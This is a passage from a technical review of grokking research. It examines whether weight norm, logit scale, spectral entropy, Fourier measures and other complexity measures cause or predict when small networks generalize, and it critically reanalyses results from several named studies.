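The paper describes the learning rate as a secondary influence that changes the time to grokking only about twofold. At ρ = 1.00, though, an eightfold increase in the learning rate cut the time from 4,077 steps to 1,256, a factor of 3.2. The exponent α also varies somewhat with the learning rate. Between ρ = 0.85 and 1.15, the published medians imply an α of about 7.3 at the lowest learning rate and 8.7 to 9.0 at the three higher ones.

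The norm has to stay high or low to change the timing of grokking much. When the team rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times ‖W‖c, and then trained normally, the norm drifted back and the median time to grokking changed by a factor of only 1.2. Holding the norm fixed at values in a narrower range, from 0.90 to 1.15 times ‖W‖c, changed the median time by a factor of 7.3. Starting with small weights and then training normally didn't speed up grokking.

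Truong and colleagues accept that, at low norms, the clamp may only reproduce the effect of a different weight decay setting. Their unclamped networks, trained with λ from 1 to 8, had the same relation between norm and grokking time as the low-norm clamped runs. They argue that this explanation doesn't apply to the delays at high norms, because no weight decay setting leads to norms of 63 to 71. But their networks with λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of 63, the value at which the clamp holds the network when ρ = 1.15. If the time to grok is inversely proportional to λ, those networks needed about 3.3 times as long as networks with λ = 1, which matches the ratio in the table. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the weight decay setting might predict much of the delay without any measurement of the norm.

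The team found that weak weight decay reproduces the high-norm runs on sparse parity, a task in which the network must find the few input bits that determine the answer.

### From the norm to the logits

The clamp changes the scale of the logits as well as the norm. The network has three weight matrices in sequence, so making every weight 15% larger makes the logits roughly 1.15³, or 1.52, times as large. If a training example has a logit of 4 for the correct answer and 0 for the only alternative, the network gives the correct answer a probability of 98.2%, and the remaining 1.8% determines how strongly the example still changes the weights. If the logits grow to 6.08 and 0, the remainder falls to 0.23%, about one-eighth as much. A larger norm could therefore slow learning simply because it makes the network overconfident.

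Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the effect of the weight norm from that of logit size by dividing the logits by a fixed number, called a temperature, before computing the loss. This changes the logits without changing the norm. With modulus 59, holding the norm 15% higher increased the time to grok from 3,675 steps to 12,600. At that higher norm, a temperature that returned the logits to their original size removed 83% of the increase, leaving about 5,200 steps. With modulus 97, it removed 89%. The temperature barely changed how long the network took to fit its training data, so it wasn't just speeding up training in general.

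Over a grid of four norms and three temperatures, Truong found that the size of the logits explained 97% of the variance in the logarithm of grokking time, and the norm added only 1–2 percentage points. Truong measured the logits at the moment of grokking, so these measurements couldn't have been used to forecast it. Changing the temperature at a fixed norm also changed the delay, which is stronger evidence that logit size affects the timing.

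Another test controlled for the possibility that constant rescaling disrupts training. Truong trained a network for 800 steps, then copied it and clamped one copy at its current norm and another at 1.15 times that norm. Both copies were rescaled in the same way, but the one with the higher norm took about 3.3 times as long to grok.

These results are for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which continues to fall as correct logits grow. Mean squared error sets a target size for the outputs, so the temperature had little effect on it. A 15% higher norm still delayed grokking by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, and the reason is unknown.

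LayerNorm, the rescaling step in most transformers, weakens the link between the weights and the logits. In a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% as they changed the amount of training data. The norm of the final weight matrix, which comes after the last LayerNorm and still affects the logits directly, varied by only 3–5%. But holding that matrix's norm above its usual value delayed grokking by at most a factor of two, and clamping an earlier group of weights had a similar effect.

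Removing LayerNorm restored the exponential law, with an α of about 15. The median time rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 73,966 at ρ = 1.15, a 103-fold increase, compared with a 9-fold increase in the simpler network. An α measured in one architecture therefore can't be used to predict the delay in another.

### Grokking while the norm rises

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, repeated the MNIST experiment with an extra loss term that rewards larger weights. The norm rose from about 100 to about 400, and the network still grokked. Truong and colleagues cite this as grokking without weight decay, but the published settings include a weight decay of 0.01, which the extra term evidently outweighed. The paper's text also gives the loss as cross-entropy, while its list of settings gives mean squared error, and the norm seems to act differently under the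 two. The experiment shows that grokking doesn't require a falling norm, but it doesn't rule out an effect on timing, because it didn't compare the same network at different fixed norms.

In *When Data Falls Short*, the networks that grokked without weight decay learned partly from the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked the same operation with a different modulus. A replacement for softmax that avoids certain rounding errors also helped them. Without the teacher, and with 30% of the examples for training, networks with no weight decay didn't grok within 15,000 iterations. With 20% of the examples, no network grokked without the teacher, with or without weight decay. These results show that a network can generalize with a growing norm when it has a good teacher, but they don't fully support the paper's broader conclusion that a falling norm isn't fundamental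 to grokking.

Rounding errors are another reason weight decay can seem necessary. According to *Grokking at the edge of numerical stability*, logits in an unregularized network can grow so far apart that the computer rounds away the smaller terms in the softmax. Parts of the gradient then become exactly zero and learning stops, sometimes before test accuracy has improved at all. Weight decay would help by keeping the logits small enough to avoid these errors.

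The clearest counterexample is in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, where Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with penalties on other properties of the weights. One penalty was on the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and favors solutions with many zeros. Another was on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and favors matrices with few independent directions. Networks grokked addition modulo 97 with either penalty, and with the L1 penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose as they generalized.

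A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the rule to learn is "return the second number", and the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and answer 2. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fit it:

| Weights | Weight norm | L1 norm | Output for inputs 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.89 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 (correct) |

Weight decay leads to the first solution, which has the smallest weight norm but gives wrong answers on new inputs. An L1 penalty leads to the second. A model that moved from the first to the second would generalize while its weight norm rose.

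Notsawo and colleagues prove a more general version. Under certain conditions on the loss, training with a small penalty first fits the data, then takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength) to reach a solution that the penalty favors. If that solution generalizes, the result is grokking. Liu and colleagues' timing formula has the same dependence, with weight decay as the penalty. The penalty can also be implicit in some problems. For example, deeper linear networks recovered sparse or low-rank solutions with no explicit regularization.

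### When the norm is a cause, a correlate or neither

The evidence that the norm affects when grokking happens is strongest for small networks that learn modular addition without LayerNorm and with cross-entropy loss. In these networks, a sustained change in the norm changes the logits, which account for most of the delay. The total norm isn't all that matters. Truong kept the total fixed but moved more of it into the output layer, which changed the time to grok by a factor of up to 2.2. However, this also changes how much the earlier layers can represent.

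In a network with LayerNorm and weight decay, the total weight norm is closer to a correlate of grokking than a cause. It can fall as the network approaches grokking, but much of that fall does not change the function the network computes. The norm is also closer to a correlate when the weights that generalize happen to be smaller but something other than their size determines when training reaches them.

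Sometimes the weight norm isn't even a useful correlate of when grokking happens. Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, trained networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST and compared two training-set sizes at each depth. The test accuracy curves differed clearly, but the norm curves largely overlapped and fell smoothly, with no sign of when generalization began. This is probably because the networks in each pair had the same initial scale and weight decay, so their norms shrank on nearly the same schedule. In that comparison, the norm gives little more information than the training step. The rank of the networks' internal signals, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, did differ between the two training-set sizes.

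Even where the weight norm affects when a network groks, it can be a poor predictor of the timing. In Truong and colleagues' modular addition runs, the norm rises while the network memorizes, peaks at around step 340 and then falls, so the network can have the same norm at two different stages of training. The delay law doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because it describes networks whose norm stays constant. It also requires ‖W‖c, which the team gets from runs that have already grokked.

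## Measures of internal structure compared with the norm during grokking

The weight norm alone often predicts the timing of grokking poorly, so several research teams have looked for measures of internal structure that follow grokking more closely. Most teams also recorded the norm, but they often didn't compare it with their own measures on equal terms.

### Fourier-based progress measures

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Nanda and colleagues, introduced the best-known alternatives. The team reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. It used the wave-based algorithm mentioned earlier, which combines waves in the inputs a and b into waves in a + b. The logit for each possible answer c is then roughly a weighted sum of terms

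cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the frequencies k that the network uses. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct, and for wrong answers the terms mostly cancel. The main network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies.

To compute the restricted loss, the team writes the logits for all input pairs as a sum of waves in a and b, keeps only the constant term and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, and calculates the loss from those. A low restricted loss means that the trigonometric algorithm can give the right answers by itself. For the excluded loss, the team deletes only the key waves and calculates the loss on the training examples. This hardly affects a network that memorizes, because memorized answers draw on many frequencies, but a network that relies on the algorithm starts to get its training examples wrong.

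Test loss stayed high until about step 9,400. By then, the excluded loss had been rising for thousands of steps and the restricted loss had begun to fall, so the network was building the algorithm long before it generalized. The sum of squared weights was also falling during this period, and it dropped sharply when the test loss did. As in the comparison with the LLC, the evidence is curves from the same run, and the team didn't test whether the sum of squared weights or the excluded and restricted losses would forecast grokking better.

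The restricted and excluded losses both require the key frequencies, which the team read off the finished network. These frequencies differ between random seeds, so nobody can compute either loss during a first run. The losses also apply only to tasks whose algorithm is already known. They are therefore better suited to explaining a completed run than to predicting a new one.

### Spectral entropy

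Spectral entropy, the measure H from the first section, doesn't require any knowledge of the algorithm. It falls as the activations concentrate in fewer directions. In the one-layer transformers that Truong and colleagues trained on addition modulo 97, it fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%. They call this average the critical threshold H* and forecast the remaining steps ΔT from the distance to it:

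ΔT = C₁(H − H*)^γ + C₂

They then fitted power laws to seven predictors at the same 1,436 checkpoints:

| Predictor | R² | Correlation with remaining steps (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minus threshold | 0.507 | 0.735 |
| Entropy | 0.379 | 0.733 |
| Weight norm | 0.074 | 0.433 |
| 1 / weight norm | 0.074 | 0.452 |
| Training error rate | −0.074 | 0.162 |
| Speed of entropy change | −0.119 | 0.041 |
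| Speed of norm change | −0.164 | 0.112 |

Only entropy had a fitted threshold, which gave it an advantage because the distance to the threshold approaches zero as the network approaches grokking, just as the remaining time does. The team could have given the norm a threshold too, by subtracting its average value at grokking. Fitting entropy without its threshold required an exponent of 15 and lowered R² by 0.13. The paper's claim that the entropy gap beats all the alternatives by a factor of at least 6.8 is true of the norm but not of plain entropy. Still, plain entropy did much better than the plain norm on both statistics, so the threshold explains only part of entropy's advantage over the norm.

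The table leaves out the training step as a predictor, but its R² can be roughly estimated from five replication runs whose grokking steps the team lists. Four grokked between steps 9,200 and 12,300, and the fifth at step 26,500. With evenly spaced checkpoints, a straight-line fit that predicts the time left until grokking from the training step would have an R² of about 0.12. That is low mainly because of the one slow run, but it suggests that entropy would have predicted grokking time better than the training step too.

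The forecasts are less accurate than they seem. In the team's test on held-out runs, the predicted grokking step was off by 3.2% on average, but they measured this error at the last checkpoint before grokking. The network was then at most 200 steps from grokking, so predicting that it would grok immediately would have been off by no more than about 1.4% of an average run. Over all checkpoints, the median error was 21%.

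In Truong and colleagues' runs, entropy at the moment of grokking averaged 0.609 and ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. They also report that entropy falls below 0.609 before every run groks, but entropy falls steadily in these runs, so one that grokked at 0.654 can't have crossed 0.609 first. The threshold also depends on the task. It was 0.655 for combining permutations of five objects, so finding it for a new task requires several completed runs, as with the critical norm ‖W‖c.

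To test whether entropy affects the timing, the team mixed 10% of another example's activations into each example's activations, which kept the entropy high. This delayed grokking from an average of 14,360 steps to 19,420. They then repeated the mixing while rescaling the weights so that their norm followed that of an ordinary run. Of these 30 runs, 28 grokked, after an average of 22,664 steps. The team concluded that entropy collapse, not the norm, is the main driver of grokking.

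The experiment shows that something other than the norm can delay grokking, but not that the norm is unimportant, because the team never changed the norm by itself. Runs with both mixing and rescaling took 3,244 steps longer than runs with mixing alone, but without a group that had only rescaling, there is no way to know whether rescaling caused the difference. Mixing also changes the training loss, since half of the loss comes from the mixed activations. In the same lead author's norm-clamp study, sustained changes to the norm had a large effect on when grokking occurred.

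As further evidence that entropy and the norm differ, the team reports a correlation of −0.248 between them, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.049 to 0.050. This interval is probably mislabelled, because it doesn't contain the estimate and is about the range expected by chance if the true correlation were zero. An ordinary 95% interval for their 1,556 checkpoints would run from roughly −0.29 to −0.20, and even that assumes checkpoints from the same run are independent.

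Entropy can also collapse without generalization. In a network without attention that the team trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. A forecast based on the entropy threshold would have wrongly predicted imminent grokking. The Fourier alignment score, a mechanistic measure, was the better predictor here because it never rose above about 0.05, compared with 0.62 at grokking in the transformers. Truong and colleagues suggest that the architecture prevented generalization. But similar networks without attention grokked modular addition in the norm-clamp study and in Manir and Rupa's experiments, so the training settings are a more likely cause.

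### Tree structure in language tasks

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, compared weight norm with a measure of grammatical structure. One of their tasks was to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "The dog that can bark is old", the first rule gives "Can the dog that bark is old?" and the second gives "Is the dog that can bark old?". The test used out-of-distribution sentences like this one, for which the two rules give different questions.

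The team trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, using ten random seeds for each depth. Many learned the grammatical rule long after their accuracy on familiar sentences had levelled off. Medium-depth transformers did so most often, and very shallow or very deep ones rarely or never did.

Their tree-structuredness score measures how far a network processes a sentence phrase by phrase. They divide the sentence into nested phrases, which form a tree. For each phrase, they compare the network's representation of it in context with its representation of the same phrase alone, and they add up the differences. They then search for the tree with the smallest total. The score is the average total over random trees minus this smallest total, so a high score means that one tree describes the network's computation much better than a typical tree does. Computing the score requires only training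 sentences.

The score rose during training at every depth, and it was highest at the depth that generalized best. The norm, divided by the number of layers, also rose at every depth but didn't identify the best one. According to the results section, the shallow networks ended with the largest norms and never generalized. According to the introduction, however, the norm increased with depth. In either case, the norm was largest at one end of the range of depths, and the best depth was in the middle.

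Dividing the total norm by the number of layers could have affected this ordering. If every layer has a norm of 10, the total norm is 14.1 for two layers and 31.6 for ten, and dividing gives 7.1 and 3.2. The shallower network would appear to have the larger norm even though the layers in both networks have the same norm. Averaging the layer norms would avoid this, but the paper doesn't specify which calculation the team used.

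The evidence for the tree score is also limited. The team plotted only three depths for each of two tasks, and a measure unrelated to generalization would rank the best of three depths first a third of the time. Depth is a training setting, so a developer could learn the best one from a few earlier runs without computing any score. Predicting which of the ten seeds at a single depth will generalize would be a harder test, but the team didn't report a score for that. They found that the trees recovered from all the networks, including those that failed the generalization test, were close to correct English syntax, so the shape of the tree didn't distinguish the successful networks.

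### Correlation traps and the late collapse

Prakash and Martin continued training long after grokking and found that test accuracy can fall while training accuracy stays perfect, which they call anti-grokking. They observed it in a three-layer classifier trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 10 million steps without weight decay, and in a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Test accuracy fell to about 50% on MNIST, where chance is 10%, and to an average of 68% on modular addition, where chance is below 1%. Both results are well above chance, although they describe test accuracy as falling back to chance.

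They tracked alpha, the eigenvalue exponent from the first section, together with a second measure, the number of correlation traps. To look for traps, their software shuffles all the entries of a weight matrix and computes the eigenvalues again. Random matrix theory gives an upper limit for the eigenvalues of a large matrix with independent, well-behaved entries, and any eigenvalue far above that limit counts as a trap. These were the averages in each phase:

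| Phase | Alpha, MNIST | First-layer traps, MNIST | Alpha, modular addition | Traps per layer, modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 4.0 | 0 | 4.1 | 0 |
| After grokking | 2.9 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| After the collapse | 1.1 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

Alpha fell during the collapse on MNIST, as Prakash and Martin's theory predicts for an overfitted network, but on modular addition it rose almost to its level before grokking. Someone who knew only alpha could not tell whether that transformer had yet to generalize or had already stopped generalizing. Prakash and Martin warn that the fit used to estimate alpha may be unreliable at this stage, partly because traps distort it.

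The traps were more consistent, but they have a simpler interpretation. Shuffling the weights removes any pattern in their arrangement but keeps their sizes, so a trap indicates that some weights are unusually large. Prakash and Martin prove that one weight can be enough, and by their formula it must be about 28 times the typical size in a layer with 200 inputs and 200 outputs. After the collapse, the first layer of the MNIST network contained a weight of −14.78, although no weight in that layer could have been larger than about 0.29 in size at the start of training. The ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight might have detected the collapse just as well, without shuffling or random matrix theory, but Prakash and Martin didn't test it.

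In the main MNIST run, the norm rose continuously, so a rising norm could mean either improvement or collapse. Three measures from Golechha's work, based on inactive neurons, weight sizes and the effect of deleting a tenth of the weights, gave no clear sign of the collapse either. In a variant that started with smaller weights, however, the norm dipped from 17.5 to 16.8 as the network grokked, then averaged 27.6 during the collapse. A few very large weights can easily cause such a rise. Adding one weight of −14.78 to a network with a norm of 16.8 would raise the norm to 22.4.

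Traps can also appear without much of a collapse. With a small amount of weight decay, the MNIST network kept nearly all its test accuracy, yet its first layer still had two traps. Its second layer had one, as did the second layer of the network that collapsed. Martin wrote WeightWatcher, the software that computes alpha and detects traps, and helped develop the theories behind them, so an independent replication would be valuable.

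*Two Speeds of Learning* classifies grokking as an artifact when it occurs under the MNIST setup's conditions of large initial weights and few images. In its analysis, the network's internal signals become less useful for telling digits apart during the delay, and the delay disappears under standard training. This criticism doesn't apply to the collapse on modular addition.

Fourier measures can detect the collapse on modular addition too. Prakash and Martin measured how much of the variation in the transformer's embedding (the vectors that represent the input numbers) lies at the three frequencies the network uses. Their figures add up to 28% before grokking, 89% after it and 12% after the collapse. In the logits, however, the signal at the strongest of those frequencies was about 48 times as powerful after the collapse as before it. A researcher who tracked only that signal would have concluded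 that the algorithm had become stronger.

### A norm that leaves out part of the weights

Sometimes a different norm is a better predictor than the weight norm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with nine learning rules, which are different ways of turning errors into weight updates. Five of the rules led to grokking in all three of their runs, and the other four led only to memorization. At epoch 300, after 2% of training, all 27 networks had perfect training accuracy and zero test accuracy.

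The total weight norm did not quite separate the networks that would later grok from the others. The largest norm among future grokkers was 42.2, and the smallest among the rest was 41.3. The team proposed a quantity q, which is the norm of only the part of the weights that lies along directions in which a tiny change to the weights leaves every logit on the training data unchanged. q did separate the two groups, with a maximum of 22.0 among future grokkers and a minimum of 27.7 among the rest.

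The earlier model with two weights shows the difference. It trains only on 1 + 1 = 2, so its output on the training data stays the same when one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount. At the memorizing solution (0, 2), the norm is 2 and q is 1.41. At the correct solution (1, 1), the norm is still 1.41 but q is 0. q measures the part of the weights that weight decay can still remove without harming the fit.

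But the advantage over the total norm is small. If the overlap involved just one learning rule from each group, the norm would still have ordered at least 95% of the pairs correctly. By the end of training, the norm separated the groups completely. It also takes much less computation than q, which requires the training data and hundreds of iterations of a numerical solver.

Sager and colleagues also found that q does not work as a general threshold. Networks with ordinary training and very weak weight decay grokked even though their q at epoch 300 was 31.3, which is above the lowest value among the memorizing networks. In that set of runs, every network with some weight decay grokked if it could fit its training data, and none without weight decay did, so the weight decay setting predicted the outcome perfectly before training began. Among networks trained with identical settings, q barely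 varied and did not consistently predict which seeds would grok.

Their main experiment is a clearer case of a structural difference that the norm misses. They adjusted training so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received an equally strong learning signal. The network learned the same Fourier algorithm with nearly the same loss and total norm, but it spread the work over far more neurons. They measure this spread with an effective neuron count,

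(a₁ + … + aₙ)² / (a₁² + … + aₙ²)

where aⱼ is the norm of neuron j's outgoing weights. The count rose from 154 to 254 of the layer's 256 neurons. The difference mattered when the networks had to learn subtraction. Those with the lower count took 640 epochs on average, and those with the higher count took 1,540. The lower-count networks had spare neurons to recruit, but they coped less well when the team deleted neurons at random. The total norm could not have predicted either result, although the effective neuron count is itself calculated from norms.

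### Measurements taken at the moment of grokking

The value of a structural measure also depends on when someone reads it. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, followed the effective rank of the embedding for 200,000 steps in networks that learned arithmetic modulo 59. Effective rank is

exp(−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …))

where each p is a squared singular value of the matrix divided by the total of the squares. A matrix with ten equally strong directions has an effective rank of 10.

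The effective rank was still falling when the networks grokked. Truong clamped the norm at various levels, and in the networks that went on to generalize fully, the rank at grokking was typically three to five times its final value, with a median of 3.3. In some of the fastest networks it fell further, from about 50 to 7. The rest of the fall took a median of about 18,000 steps in modular addition, roughly as long as grokking had taken.

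Networks with similar ranks at grokking can also differ later. With the norm clamped at the critical value ‖W‖c, the embedding's rank was 46 at grokking and 42 at the end, compared with 48 and about 12 when the norm was held 5% higher. The first network's test accuracy still levelled off near 99%, so a network can answer nearly every test question correctly without a low-rank embedding. Truong excluded this network from the main statistics because it never generalized fully.

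The size of the error varies with the setup. The rank at grokking was two to seven times its final value when Truong used ordinary weight decay instead of the clamp, but only 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm added, much more of the transformer's compression happened after grokking, though this result comes from a few seeds. Truong doesn't identify any published study that drew a wrong conclusion from such a reading.

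The entropy paper, which has the same lead author, contains a mild example. Its threshold of 0.609 was measured at grokking, and entropy fell by another 0.039 on average by the end of training. For activations with 128 dimensions, that corresponds to a fall in effective rank from about 19 to 16. The threshold can still be used for forecasting, but it doesn't describe the finished network.

Other measures settle earlier. Truong cites a study in which a measure of how well the parts of the Fourier circuit are synchronized reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking. But a measure that seems to have settled can still change much later. In some runs with weak weight decay, the effective rank stayed at about 22 for a long time after grokking, then fell to about 4 while the weight norm roughly doubled.

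## Ranking complexity measures across many trained networks

Most grokking experiments follow a few small networks through training. A measure that tracks generalization during one training run can still rank separate, finished networks badly. Since 2019, several teams have tested predictors of generalization on hundreds or thousands of networks. They often call these predictors complexity measures, because in theory a less complex network should have a smaller generalization gap.

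### Varying one setting at a time

Jiang and colleagues trained image classifiers with three values for each of seven settings: batch size (the number of examples per training step), dropout (how often training switches off random neurons), learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer (the training algorithm). This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and repeats with new random seeds and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01, and fewer than 5% did not reach that loss.

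They scored every measure with Kendall's τ over all the networks, and again with Ψ, their name for the average τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting. All seven settings count equally. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Measure | τ over all networks | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
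| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Steps to reach a training loss of 0.1 | −0.264 | −0.279 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |

A positive score means that networks with higher values of the measure had larger generalization gaps, as expected of a complexity measure. The weight norm did barely better than chance. It ranked networks moderately well when only depth varied (0.330) and badly when only dropout varied (−0.516), because more dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the norm. The path norm, which sums the products of squared weights along every route from input to output, did much better.

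The spectral norm of a layer is its largest singular value, the most that the layer can stretch an input. Theorists have used the product of these norms over all layers to derive upper limits on the generalization gap. The spectral bound in the table comes from this work and had a strong correlation in the wrong direction. Reversing its sign would give a τ of 0.537, higher than that of any other measure in the table except the noisy true gap. But most of this correlation comes from differences in depth. The team also calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much information the bound gives about the gap once one setting is known. The result was 0.08 when that setting was depth and between 0.20 and 0.28 when it was any other.

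Sharpness was the most successful kind of measure. It measures how large the most damaging change to the weights can be, relative to each weight's size, before the network misclassifies 10% of its training examples. A network that tolerates only tiny changes is sharp. This measure had a positive score for all seven settings. The paper describes it as better than the true gap with added noise that has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. That is correct for Ψ but not for τ over all the networks, where sharpness scored 0.484 and the noisy gap 0.714. Sharpness also takes far more computation than a norm, because finding the most damaging change requires repeated passes over training data.

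Two measures of the training process did fairly well. Networks that took more steps to reach a training loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller generalization gaps, although the number of further steps to reach 0.01 was almost unrelated to the gap. Gradient noise is how much the proposed weight update varies between batches of data. Networks with more of it at the end of training had larger gaps, whichever setting varied. Counting the steps to 0.1 requires no extra computation, and with its sign reversed, this count predicted the gap much better than the weight norm did.

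The training settings were an even stronger baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for each setting, such as that deeper networks and higher dropout lead to smaller gaps. They scored each rule only on its own setting, with results from −0.055 for the optimizer to 0.969 for dropout. If we combined the seven rules by adding up their rankings, the combined predictor would follow the relevant rule whenever two networks differed in a single setting. Its Ψ would therefore be the average of the seven scores, about 0.59, compared with 0.516 for sharpness. The rules can rank these networks before they are trained, but they came from experience with similar classifiers and might fail elsewhere.

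### Scoring measures by their worst failure

A measure that predicts generalization well on average can still fail consistently under some conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that a theory of generalization should hold under all the conditions it covers, so it scored each measure on its worst result.

They varied learning rate, width, depth, dataset and the number of training examples. Each comparison is between two configurations that differ in one of these. Each configuration has 10 networks, so a comparison has 100 pairs, and the sign-error is the share of pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order. The sign-error equals (1 − τ)/2, so a Ψ of 0.516 corresponds to an average sign-error of about 24%. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalization gap was too small to distinguish from noise, which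 removed all but 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

They tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs. For every measure, there was at least one comparison in which it ordered all the pairs wrongly. Looking at one setting at a time gave a more useful picture:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though the number of training examples would do the same. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms instead rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
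- Norms did better than other measures when only the learning rate changed.
- For changes in depth, many measures failed in most comparisons. One based on flatness (the opposite of sharpness) worked when depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5.
- No measure was reliable for changes in width.

The worst-case score is so strict that a measure that is right in 999 comparisons and completely wrong in one gets the worst possible result. That strictness makes sense for a theory that claims to explain generalization, but someone who only wants to pick a good network may care more about the average. The worst-case score is most useful for finding the conditions under which a measure fails.

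Even the averages in the two studies differ. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than chance when depth changed, while Jiang and colleagues found several that did well. This may be because most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout and none in the later one did, and because the later study filtered out noisy comparisons.

### The 2020 competition and later measures

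*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) invited researchers to propose measures that could predict generalization for a wide range of networks. According to *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021), the teams in first and second place used measures of sharpness and of how networks respond to perturbations. Their success is consistent with the 2019 results.

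Later studies found other measures that beat the norms. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* proposes prunability, the smallest fraction of weights a network can keep, with the rest set to zero, without its training loss rising by more than 10%. In one example, wider classifiers had lower test error but scored higher on a norm-based measure, which wrongly predicted that they would generalize worse. The number of weights left after pruning also rose with width, but the fraction fell along with the test error. The bound that motivates prunability multiplies the squared weight norm by the fraction of weights kept, so a large norm matters less in a network that needs few of its weights.

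Jaegerman and colleagues trained 6,720 networks with different learning rates, weight decay, optimizers and layer widths. The effective rank of the weight matrices predicted both test accuracy and the generalization gap more reliably than Frobenius or spectral norms. In a single run of a larger classifier, effective rank began to follow test accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, and the norms only after about 60. But across existing networks with different types of layers, none of the measures had a correlation above 0.5. The team didn't compare effective rank with a prediction from the training settings, which might have done well because they had varied those settings deliberately.

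### Simpson's paradox in the competition networks

Martin and Mahoney reanalyzed about 150 of the competition's networks: 96 trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Both sets contain groups of networks with the same depth but different training settings, and Simpson's paradox appears in the SVHN networks. Six made-up networks show how it can happen:

| Depth | Norm | Test accuracy |
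|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 7 | 70% |
| Shallow | 8 | 72% |
| Shallow | 9 | 74% |
| Deep | 1 | 80% |
| Deep | 2 | 82% |
| Deep | 3 | 84% |

At each depth, networks with higher norms have higher accuracy, so τ is 1. Pooling the networks gives 15 pairs. The six pairs within a depth follow that trend, but the nine pairs across depths reverse it, so the pooled τ is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. The linear correlation for the pooled networks is −0.84.

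Choosing the lowest norm overall gives a deep network with 80% accuracy, which is better than any shallow one. The same rule picks the worst network when the choice is limited to shallow ones. Adding depth to the predictor removes the contradiction, because accuracy is exactly 56 + 2 × norm for the shallow networks and 78 + 2 × norm for the deep ones.

Martin and Mahoney had earlier proposed a measure called AlphaHat, which combines shape and scale. For each layer, it multiplies the exponent α by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, λmax, and then adds up the layers:

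AlphaHat = α₁ log₁₀ λmax,₁ + … + α_L log₁₀ λmax,L

For two layers with exponents 3 and 4 and largest eigenvalues 100 and 10, AlphaHat is 3 × log₁₀ 100 + 4 × log₁₀ 10 = 10. Doubling every weight raises it to 14.2, entirely because the eigenvalues grow. The version in the paper's appendix divides this sum by the number of layers, which makes it better for comparing networks of different depths, since a sum can grow just because a network has more layers.

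The shape part is alpha, the average exponent. The scale part is the average logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, which is equivalent to a log spectral norm. In the SVHN networks, the spectral norm fell as accuracy rose across depths, as learning theory predicts, but rose with accuracy within each depth. Alpha did the opposite, matching its theory only within each depth. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the spectral norm rose with accuracy and alpha fell, both within each group and across the pooled groups.

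These are the average values of τ between each measure and test accuracy within groups of equal depth:

| Measure | CIFAR-10 networks | SVHN networks |
|---|---|---|
| Log spectral norm | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Log Frobenius norm | 0.07 | −0.57 |
| Alpha | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| AlphaHat | 0.11 | −0.53 |

Alpha had the most consistent direction, with a negative τ in all ten groups. But if we ignore the sign, the spectral norm was a stronger predictor on CIFAR-10, and the Frobenius norm came close to alpha on SVHN. The Frobenius norm's direction changed among the CIFAR-10 groups, where its τ ranged from −0.30 to 0.58, so nobody could know in advance whether a high value was good.

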